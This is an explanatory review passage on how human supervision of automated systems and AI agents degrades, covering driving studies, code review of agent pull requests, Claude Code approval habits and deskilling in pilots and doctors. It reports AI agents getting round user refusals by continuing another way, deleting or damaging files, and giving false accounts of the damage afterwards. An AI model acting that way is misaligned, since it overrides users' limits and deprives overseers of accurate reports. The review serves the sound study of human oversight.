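In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force was worried that radar operators were missing targets, and Mackworth devised an experiment to find out why. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported whenever it skipped one. Their detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. The task stayed the same throughout, so this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, came from the time they had spent on it. However, their job was simple in that anyone who saw a skip knew to report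 it.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* is a simulator study comparing people driving by hand with people supervising a car that steered and controlled its own speed. When a hazard appeared, the supervisors made their first relevant manoeuvre later and with less time left before a collision. In one event, the supervisors and manual drivers also differed in when they first looked at the hazard, but the researchers suspect that this result was due to chance. Most of the delay seems to have arisen after the drivers had seen the hazard.

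The most striking evidence of such a delay comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a Swedish test-track study of 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. After 30 minutes the car in front swerved, revealing a stationary object about three seconds ahead. The object, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car, had also been briefly visible from a bend more than ten seconds earlier.

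In the first of three experiments, the researchers told 30 drivers to supervise the car but gave them little information about its limits. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared. In this experiment the car braked by itself, and only one driver began to steer before it did.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake, and the researchers tried to prepare the drivers better. Some drivers read a two-page manual, and others took a half-hour class with videos of situations in which the car would not detect an obstacle. All of them got a reminder if they looked away too much, and half of those who took the class also got one if they let go of the wheel.

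| Preparation | Reminders | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Class | Eyes on the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Class | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object. The reminders kept most drivers' eyes on the road, and those told to hold the wheel generally did, but neither measure prevented the crashes. The groups are too small to show that holding the wheel does not help. A rough 95 per cent interval for its effect on the crash rate runs from a decrease of 16 percentage points to an increase of 29.

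In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used the videos of these 76 drivers to time their reactions. All but one kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. The drivers told to hold the wheel steered no earlier than the others, which is somewhat stronger evidence against the hands-on rule than the crash counts are.

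After the drive, the participants rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the object. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 had crashed, while none of the other 30 had. High-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same moment, between seven and eight seconds before the car reached the object. But the typical high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching it, and the typical low-trust driver 1.9 seconds before. At 70 km/h, the difference is about 16 metres. The high-trust drivers had noticed that something was unusual but seem to have waited for the car to deal with it.

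The drivers' accounts support this reading. Nearly all who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although they had learned beforehand that it might not. However, Pipkorn and colleagues asked for the trust ratings only afterwards, and a driver who has just hit an obstacle may say he trusted the car in order to explain why he did nothing. The researchers assigned the training and the reminders but not the trust, so they describe the link between trust and crashing as an association, not a proven cause.

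Fifteen minutes before the drivers who read the manual met the garbage bag, their car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 did nothing about it. Five of the 16 then hit the bag. Researchers had reason to think that people respond worst to the first failure of a system that has worked well, and that they would do better after a warning like the drift. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, or that people may regain their trust within 15 minutes. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because no comparison group met the same bag without the drift.

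The 28 per cent figure comes from a test track, and the rate on a real road could be higher or lower. The participants knew they were in an experiment and may have been watching for a surprise. But a safety driver sat behind them, and some said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous in a controlled test. The participants were also Volvo employees, who may have trusted a Volvo more than other drivers would. With 76 drivers, chance alone leaves a range of about 19 to 39 per cent.

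### From steering a car to judging a plan

A supervisor who stops an AI agent needs different skills from a driver who steers around an obstacle. The driver already knows how to steer, the obstacle grows larger as the car approaches, and he can see at once whether his action is working. The wholesaler's supervisor has no comparable signal that two suppliers' names have been confused. She has to compare records and decide what the agent was trying to do. A takeover time of 2.72 seconds is therefore almost useless for estimating how long she will need.

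In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris had participants do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend decisions. When the system failed, the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide, although the task required no quick hand movements. The amount of control people had while the system was working was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. This supports Bainbridge's claim that watching a process gives a person a weaker grasp of it than running it does.

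The Volvo result may carry over similarly. A supervisor can have the right window open and see the unfamiliar bank details, yet assume that the agent has already checked them. She could then obey a rule that she must click "approve" without deciding anything, as a driver could with the rule about holding the wheel. This is an argument by analogy, and experiments with approval screens are a better test.

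Most of these sessions lasted between half an hour and two hours. That was long enough for a quarter of the drivers on the Volvo track to rely on the car when they should have acted, but researchers need field records to learn how people supervise a system after months of using it. The Endsley and Kiris result suggests that the wholesaler could have its supervisor match some of the invoices to suppliers herself before she sees the agent's choice. She might then notice a wrong match sooner, but an afternoon's experiment could not show whether she would still compare them carefully a year later.

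## Field records of how supervision changes over weeks and months

Field records can cover months of supervision, but researchers don't control the conditions. Drivers decide when to switch the automation on, and manufacturers update the software halfway through a trial. Usually nobody knows how many faults there were to catch, so most field studies measure how people behave but can't show whether they would have intervened when needed.

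### A month with a car that steers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, ran a four-week trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in the centre of its lane. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With cruise control alone, they did so about as often as when driving by hand, or less.

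IIHS revised the size of the effect reported in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which originally covered 20 drivers, ten of them in a Range Rover. After finding errors in the coding of the Volvo footage, IIHS recoded all of it and dropped the Range Rover data because they had not gone through the same checks. In the corrected results, the Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

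The figure of 17 may come from a different comparison. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same ten drivers, together with 19 new ones, in *Rinse and repeat*. They found that in the last two weeks, the odds of hands-free driving were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as when driving by hand. With Pilot Assist, the odds in the last two weeks were about 10 times those in the first two, with a 95 per cent interval from about 3 to 33. The ten drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 per cent of their time with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight and 6.2 per cent in the second.

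For motorway driving, analysts also noted when each of the 29 drivers was handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming or reaching for something. The table gives the share of driving time spent on these activities, with weeks 1 and 2 first in each cell and weeks 3 and 4 second.

| Drivers | Hours with Pilot Assist | Other activities, with Pilot Assist | Other activities, driving by hand |
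|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, 2016–17 | 1.6 / 1.0 | 5.7% / 18.8% | 12.1% / 16.8% |
| Ten, 2017–18 | 2.4 / 0.6 | 7.4% / 24.7% | 12.8% / 9.6% |
| Nine, 2018–19 | 18.0 / 7.9 | 31.8% / 33.7% | 15.2% / 18.7% |

Drivers from the first two years initially spent a smaller share of their time on other activities with Pilot Assist than without it, but a larger share by the end. These increases are based on very little driving. The 24.7 per cent figure for 2017–18 comes from a combined total of about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist use by ten people, about nine minutes of which they spent on other activities. Nearly all of that time went to eating, grooming and similar activities, in roughly two dozen episodes, so a few long meals could account for much of the rise. For the 2016–17 drivers, the 95 per cent interval for the increase just includes zero.

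While using Pilot Assist, the 2018–19 drivers spent about a third of their time on other things from the start. This does not rule out a gradual change, because they may have got used to the system within days. On average, each of them drove with it for two hours in the first fortnight, whereas a 2016–17 driver used it for about 16 minutes in the whole month. If they did adapt that quickly, hours of use would be a better measure of habituation than weeks.

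The trial cannot confirm this, because too much else differed. By 2018, Volvo's dealers had installed one update after which the steering dropped out less often, and another that made the warnings more urgent. The researchers had started to recruit people who drove long distances on motorways, and their training now stressed the system's benefits rather than its limits, as it had before. Drivers in all three years also chose when to use Pilot Assist. A driver may have switched it on in order to eat a sandwich, in which case the automation made the distraction easier but did not cause it.

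### Quicker responses with less attention

A second IIHS trial shows how drivers can get better at responding to a system's reminders while paying less attention to the road. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who had never used partial automation and then drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car's Autopilot monitored attention only through a sensor in the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no turning force for a while, the car showed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel. If the driver did nothing, the alarms escalated until the car stopped and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

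Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within three seconds. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent, while escalations fell by 64 per cent. In the seconds around each reminder, the drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after a reminder stopped.

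The fall in escalations is the less certain result, because there were only 72 and a single driver accounted for at least 12. The rest of the pattern is easy to explain, because the drivers had thousands of chances to practise clearing reminders and could do so without looking at the road. A company that judged these drivers by their response times would have concluded they were improving.

Drivers may respond more slowly to real handovers over time. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, analysed reports filed in California by companies testing self-driving cars. The test drivers took over in 0.83 seconds on average, but their reaction times lengthened as the autonomous miles added up. Dixit and colleagues suggest that the drivers had come to trust the cars more. That is plausible, but companies also change their software and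 routes as testing goes on, so later handovers may have been less urgent. The average is so short that it probably reflects test drivers who were watching the road, and it is weak evidence of how quickly a distracted driver would respond.

### Reviewers of agent-written code

Software projects have better records of supervision than cars do, because their tools log every review. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that someone else reviews before it becomes part of the program. AI agents now submit pull requests too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests in public projects over about seven months. It tracked how reviews changed with experience for 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these requests.

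| Measure | Early | Late | Reviews compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Earlier and later half |

Approval rose less between the earlier and later halves, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, than between the first and last tenths. About half of the reviewers came to approve more often, 28 per cent less often, and the rest did not change. Even in their last tenth, reviewers approved fewer than half of the requests and mostly left comments without a verdict.

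Yu and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations for the rise in approval of agents' requests. The requests did not get shorter over the period, so smaller changes do not explain the rise. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either. In January 2025 they approved 30.7 per cent of agents' requests and 37.8 per cent of those written by people in the same projects. By June the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1 per cent, and the rate for agents was about ten percentage points higher.

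That comparison uses monthly averages across many reviewers. Only 26 people had reviewed enough agent-written code in both the earlier and later months to be tracked individually. The comparison also doesn't explain the fall for human-written code. If programmers increasingly gave routine changes to agents and kept the difficult ones themselves, the two rates would move apart even if reviewers were as careful as before.

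Another check compared how approval changed with reviewers' experience and with the calendar date. If the agents had improved, approval should have risen with the date, but in the researchers' statistical models it rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because experience and date increase together for any one reviewer, and the typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, which makes the two effects hard to distinguish.

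The argument for lost scrutiny therefore depends mainly on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust an agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. But comments, like interventions, become rarer when there are fewer faults to find. If the agents' code got better, the same reviewers would approve more and comment less, which is the pattern in the data.

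The study does not measure code quality, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. The companies behind the main agents all updated them during 2025.

The longer delay is also ambiguous because it runs from submission to review, and so includes the time a request spent waiting. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had growing backlogs and spent less time inspecting each request, but nobody timed the inspection. The delay matters mainly as a possible sign of overload, since a reviewer with a long queue has a reason to approve whatever looks acceptable.

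### From approving actions to interrupting them

People who use coding agents can change their method of supervision as well as how carefully they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the figures behind the change that Digital Watch reported among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work by the agent and typically lasts 45 seconds.

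Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same figures more sceptically, as more freedom for the agent without much more intervention. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

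Part of the rise in interruptions may come from the switch to automatic approval. A new user who dislikes a proposed action can refuse it when the agent asks, whereas a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. A comparison of how often the two groups correct the agent would have to count both refusals and interruptions.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stopped the agent to correct it or supply missing technical context in 32 per cent of cases. In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If those shares are the same at every level of experience, corrections rise with experience from about 1.6 to 2.9 per cent of turns.

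The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. People who use the tool that heavily may have supervised differently from beginners from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the shift may reflect the default settings, which steer beginners towards approving each action.

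Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more likely that people stepped in less because they had less need to. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and a successful task can still cause damage.

Claude Code users get far more exposure than the drivers in the IIHS trials, averaging 20 hours of use a week in a later Anthropic analysis. If habituation depends on hours of use, a new user could become as habituated in a day as a Volvo driver did in a month. People also seem to supervise least on the tasks that are hardest to supervise. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some human involvement was visible in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent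 on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

### Data that would separate lost scrutiny from better monitoring

A rising approval rate could mean that supervisors have stopped checking or that they have learned when checking is worthwhile. To tell which, researchers need to know what the supervisors missed.

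For code review, researchers could take a random sample of requests from each reviewer's early and late periods and give them to new reviewers who know neither the date nor the original verdict. They could then compare the share of faulty requests that the original reviewer approved in each period. Seeded faults of constant difficulty would show the change more directly.

For Claude Code, the most informative measure would be the time from the agent's first wrong step to the user's interruption. A user who is monitoring the agent should stop it soon after that step, while one who only checks the result will stop it late or not at all. Counting interruptions can miss this difference because both users can have the same total. Researchers would also have to follow the same people as they gained experience and compare tasks of similar difficulty.

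Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a laboratory test in which the researchers knew where the faults were. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it was wrong and failed an automatic check, and in two it was wrong but passed it. The participants knew the check covered only basic functions.

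Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults that the check had let through. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they still rated their confidence at least four out of five. They did some checking beyond what the task required in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, and in five of these the participant did not see what it meant. In one task, the agent had written a billing program that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the fault. A participant had to think to enter a charge with an equal refund, and then notice that the balance was not zero.

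Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of these faults and beginners fixed 17 per cent, but those groups had only seven and six people. Previous experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users develop sharper instincts for when to intervene, because the 36 participants did short tasks with an unfamiliar agent, whereas users may build those instincts over hundreds of sessions with one product.

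A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task that had failed the check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the result is a hint at most. It would fit one explanation of the Volvo test-track crashes, that drivers regain their trust within 15 minutes of a failure.

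### What people say about clicking through

Interviews and surveys can show why people approve requests without reading them, which logs cannot. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permission requests. About a third (33.6 per cent) said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. Answering another question, 69.2 per cent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, while 40.2 per cent said they let agents run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, so some presumably do both, depending on the task.

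"Approval fatigue" covers several different experiences in these interviews. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a while because the requests were always similar. This is habituation in the strict sense, a response to many uneventful requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool. A third, with three hours to deliver work, would not read anything and would just test whether the result ran.

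Each of these problems probably needs a different remedy. Sending fewer requests would help a person who has to click every ten seconds, but it might do little for someone who has learned that requests are always harmless, and nothing for someone with a deadline in three hours.

Of the respondents, 76.6 per cent said they still checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete files or gain wider privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it fails when a harmful action looks familiar.

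Self-reports probably make supervision look better than it is. Of the survey respondents, 70.1 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues think the survey likely undercounts people who have become less careful. The sample is also not representative, because the researchers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, where people with strong opinions about agents may be more likely to reply.

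Before their laboratory test, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI and found that people differ in whether they notice their own lapses. One was aware of not checking and called it a problem of discipline. Another said "I might not even realize" it when busy. Several noticed only when something went visibly wrong, such as an AI system citing an article that did not exist. A warning to be careful might help users who don't notice their lapses, but may do less for those who already know about them.

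Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission requests. That rate could be right if that many requests are harmless, or it could show that people have stopped reading them. They conclude that a company that uses past approvals to decide what an agent may do without asking cannot tell which is true, and may give the agent standing permission for actions that a tired user approved out of habit.

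Refusing a request does not always work either. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. An agent may treat a refusal as ruling out one action when the user meant to rule out the whole approach.

### When agents damage files

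Public complaints show what can happen after people stop reading requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of someone finding a way for this to happen. Harm had occurred in 158 of them. The paper looks for causes in the model, the software that runs its commands, and the user's review, and a single report could have several causes.

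The user's review was a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of permission requests users receive per session. Some protections make this more likely. When a restricted environment blocks legitimate work, the software repeatedly asks for permission to run a command outside it, until the user turns the restriction off. One user disabled deletion protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

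In 31 reports, the request did not include enough information for the user to make a decision. Requests typically show the agent's proposed command, but not which files it will change. A command to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it permits whatever the script contains. Even a careful reader cannot catch a harmful action from such a request, so inattention does not really explain these failures. But uninformative requests may encourage inattention, because people have little reason to read them.

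These reports cannot show how often agents cause damage, or whether automatic approval makes damage more likely. Automatic approval appears in 28 per cent of the reports, but Claude Code users run 20 to 40 per cent of their sessions with it, so it may be no more common in the reports than in ordinary use. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 products and include weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone. A proper estimate would need the number of sessions with and without automatic approval, and the damage in each group.

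Where the reports describe what the agent did after the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent of cases and gave a false account in another 11 per cent. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83 per cent of the cases where this is known. The share for agents in general is surely lower, because users don't report harm they never notice, such as a missing file.

Noticing the problem quickly often did not help. Of the cases where the outcome is known, 40 per cent involved a loss that nobody could fully reverse, and another 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair. This limits the case for moving from approval to monitoring. An agent can delete a folder in less than a second, so even an attentive user may not be able to interrupt in time. For such actions, the user has to refuse beforehand or have a copy that the agent cannot reach.

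## Studies of whether people can still do the task by hand

When an agent is stopped partway through a task, someone has to finish the work by hand. That person may have lost motor skill, such as the practised hand and eye movements that hold an aircraft at a steady speed. They may have lost the reasoning skill needed to diagnose a problem and decide what to do next. Or they may not know the current state of the work, such as which invoices the agent has already paid this morning.

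These losses need different remedies. Training can restore movements and reasoning, but the wholesaler's supervisor can know what her agent did at 10:15 only if she followed the work or gets a reliable account of it. Researchers usually test for lost skill by taking the automation away and measuring how well people perform without it. The results show a loss only if someone also measured the same people earlier.

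### Airline pilots without their automation

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly by instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their well-learned hand-eye skills but had become significantly worse at reasoning tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. All had trained thoroughly in flying on the basic instruments, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make)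 switched off.

The pilots handled the aircraft fairly well without the flight director or automatic engine power. On the arrival, they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be chance. When they climbed away from an abandoned landing, they did worse steering by hand with both aids on than with both off. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the aids and 2 of 32 without them, so taking back part of a task may be harder than taking back all of it.

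The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and starts each leg of the route, and had them use radio beacons instead. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Fifteen still remembered how to tune a beacon, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

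The researchers then secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and introduced three faults. The table gives the number of pilots, out of 16.

| Fault | Remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Left altitude or heading, or neared a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter wrong | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| One heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

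The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 faults but correctly diagnosed only 37, often too late to keep the aircraft on course. When the airspeed reading was false, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times. Most lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should, but only five added engine power.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so some of the pilots' reasoning may always have been weak. The conditions were also harsh, because most of the pilots did not know the airport and the copilot had been told not to offer advice.

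About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, the researchers asked each pilot what he was thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suspect that pilots who habitually stop following the automation let their reasoning skills decay. But a pilot with intact skills could also lose track of the flight because his mind wandered that day, and more navigation training would not help him much.

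The experiment detected no effect of recent practice on how well these pilots handled the aircraft, but only two of them had practised without both aids, so it was very unlikely to detect one. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) did link airline pilots' manual handling to their recent flying experience. According to Casner and colleagues' summary of that study, the pilots were rusty but made few errors that mattered operationally.

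### The colonoscopy study and the objections to it

One study of doctors includes a before-and-after comparison. In a colonoscopy, the doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145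 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. The case that clinicians lose skill therefore depends heavily on the Polish result, which has serious weaknesses.

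The centres became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the later figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said fatigue or lack of time could explain the lower rate, in a comment that the Science Media Centre Spain republished from its UK counterpart. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, since the researchers did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come.

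Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. Based on randomised trials, people had expected AI to add about 8 percentage points. If only the doctors' unaided skill had declined, AI should have made up for at least some of the loss, so something else, such as workload or a change in patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. But the drop could be chance, and doctors who had stopped searching carefully would also find fewer adenomas with AI on.

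Even if the decline is real, it may not be a loss of skill. These doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when it is off. Doctors inspect the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, so withdrawal times would have helped show whether they were searching less thoroughly, but there were no data on this. In a reply printed with a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

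A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
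|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. For the experienced doctors, however, the 95 per cent interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a moderate decline.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear over time after doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring about lasting skill but less so about overrides, which depend on the first few cases after the machine fails. The experienced doctors averaged 174 examinations each in the last phase, so a short dip at the beginning would hardly affect the total.

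*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, reports on a Japanese hospital that is closer to the Polish case because it put AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline between 2021 and 2023, but doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which could hide some loss. Overall, a lasting loss among experienced endoscopists looks unlikely, but they may search less well on days without AI while they still use it on others.

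### Skills that people never acquire

These pilots and doctors had learned their work before the automation arrived, or at least without depending on it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people who were still learning. They randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor of a coding agent needs most. The assisted group finished slightly faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

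The programmers who used AI had not known the library before, so they failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one that a refresher course could restore. The same-day quiz also could not measure whether they would have caught up after a month of using the library.

An organisation may not notice this problem for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI adoption mostly show people using skills they already have, and seldom show whether they are forming new ones. If the wholesaler's supervisor paid suppliers by hand for ten years before the agent arrived, her record is little evidence of whether a successor who learns the job from the agent could do it by hand.

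The effect seems to depend on how people use the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for AI did worse in the last round. However, participants chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that the researchers link to AI use was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who also appeared on the rosters of two elite contests. Among recent entrants who reached one of these contests, a shift towards the pattern was associated with better performance without AI. The researchers attribute this to selection,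 since people who let AI replace their practice seldom qualify, while those who use it to practise better do. An elite group's good results therefore do not show that AI is harmless for everyone who starts out.

### Whether oversight itself erodes the ability to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers need to know the task well but do less of it themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that their critical judgement fades too. People maintain that judgement by looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, and the agent now does most of that. Someone who has only done the task with an agent may never learn it well enough to oversee the agent.

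The part about newcomers has the best support because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned people to the two conditions. For experienced people, the evidence is mixed. The pilots showed weak reasoning, but there was no earlier measurement to compare against, and the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity, but a change in brain activity during a task does not show that a person has lost a skill.

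None of these studies isolates the effect of supervising automation. The endoscopists still steered the instrument and made every decision, and the programmers were learning. The pilots came closest to supervising, and those who kept their attention on the flight did better. If their attention caused the difference, the loss of skill comes from supervising passively, and following the automation closely may even preserve skill.

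Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would not give overseers what they need, because a person needs the same weakened abilities to judge an explanation. The pilots' experience fits this argument. Correct altimeters were available elsewhere in the cockpit, but five of the 16 pilots did not check them, and all five then strayed from their altitude.

### How much practice preserves which skill

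The obvious remedy is to have people do the work by hand occasionally. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular exercises without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work, but they tested neither. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes maintaining skills cost-effectively as a decades-old problem for system developers. The problem is worst for tasks that soldiers may never perform for real but must always be ready to do.

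Hand-eye skills need the least practice to maintain. Mengelkoch and colleagues concluded that pilots should learn these skills well and then practise them occasionally, but should practise the reasoning more often, however well they had learned it. The flying rules that Casner and colleagues describe follow the same pattern. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but can go only six months and still fly on instruments.

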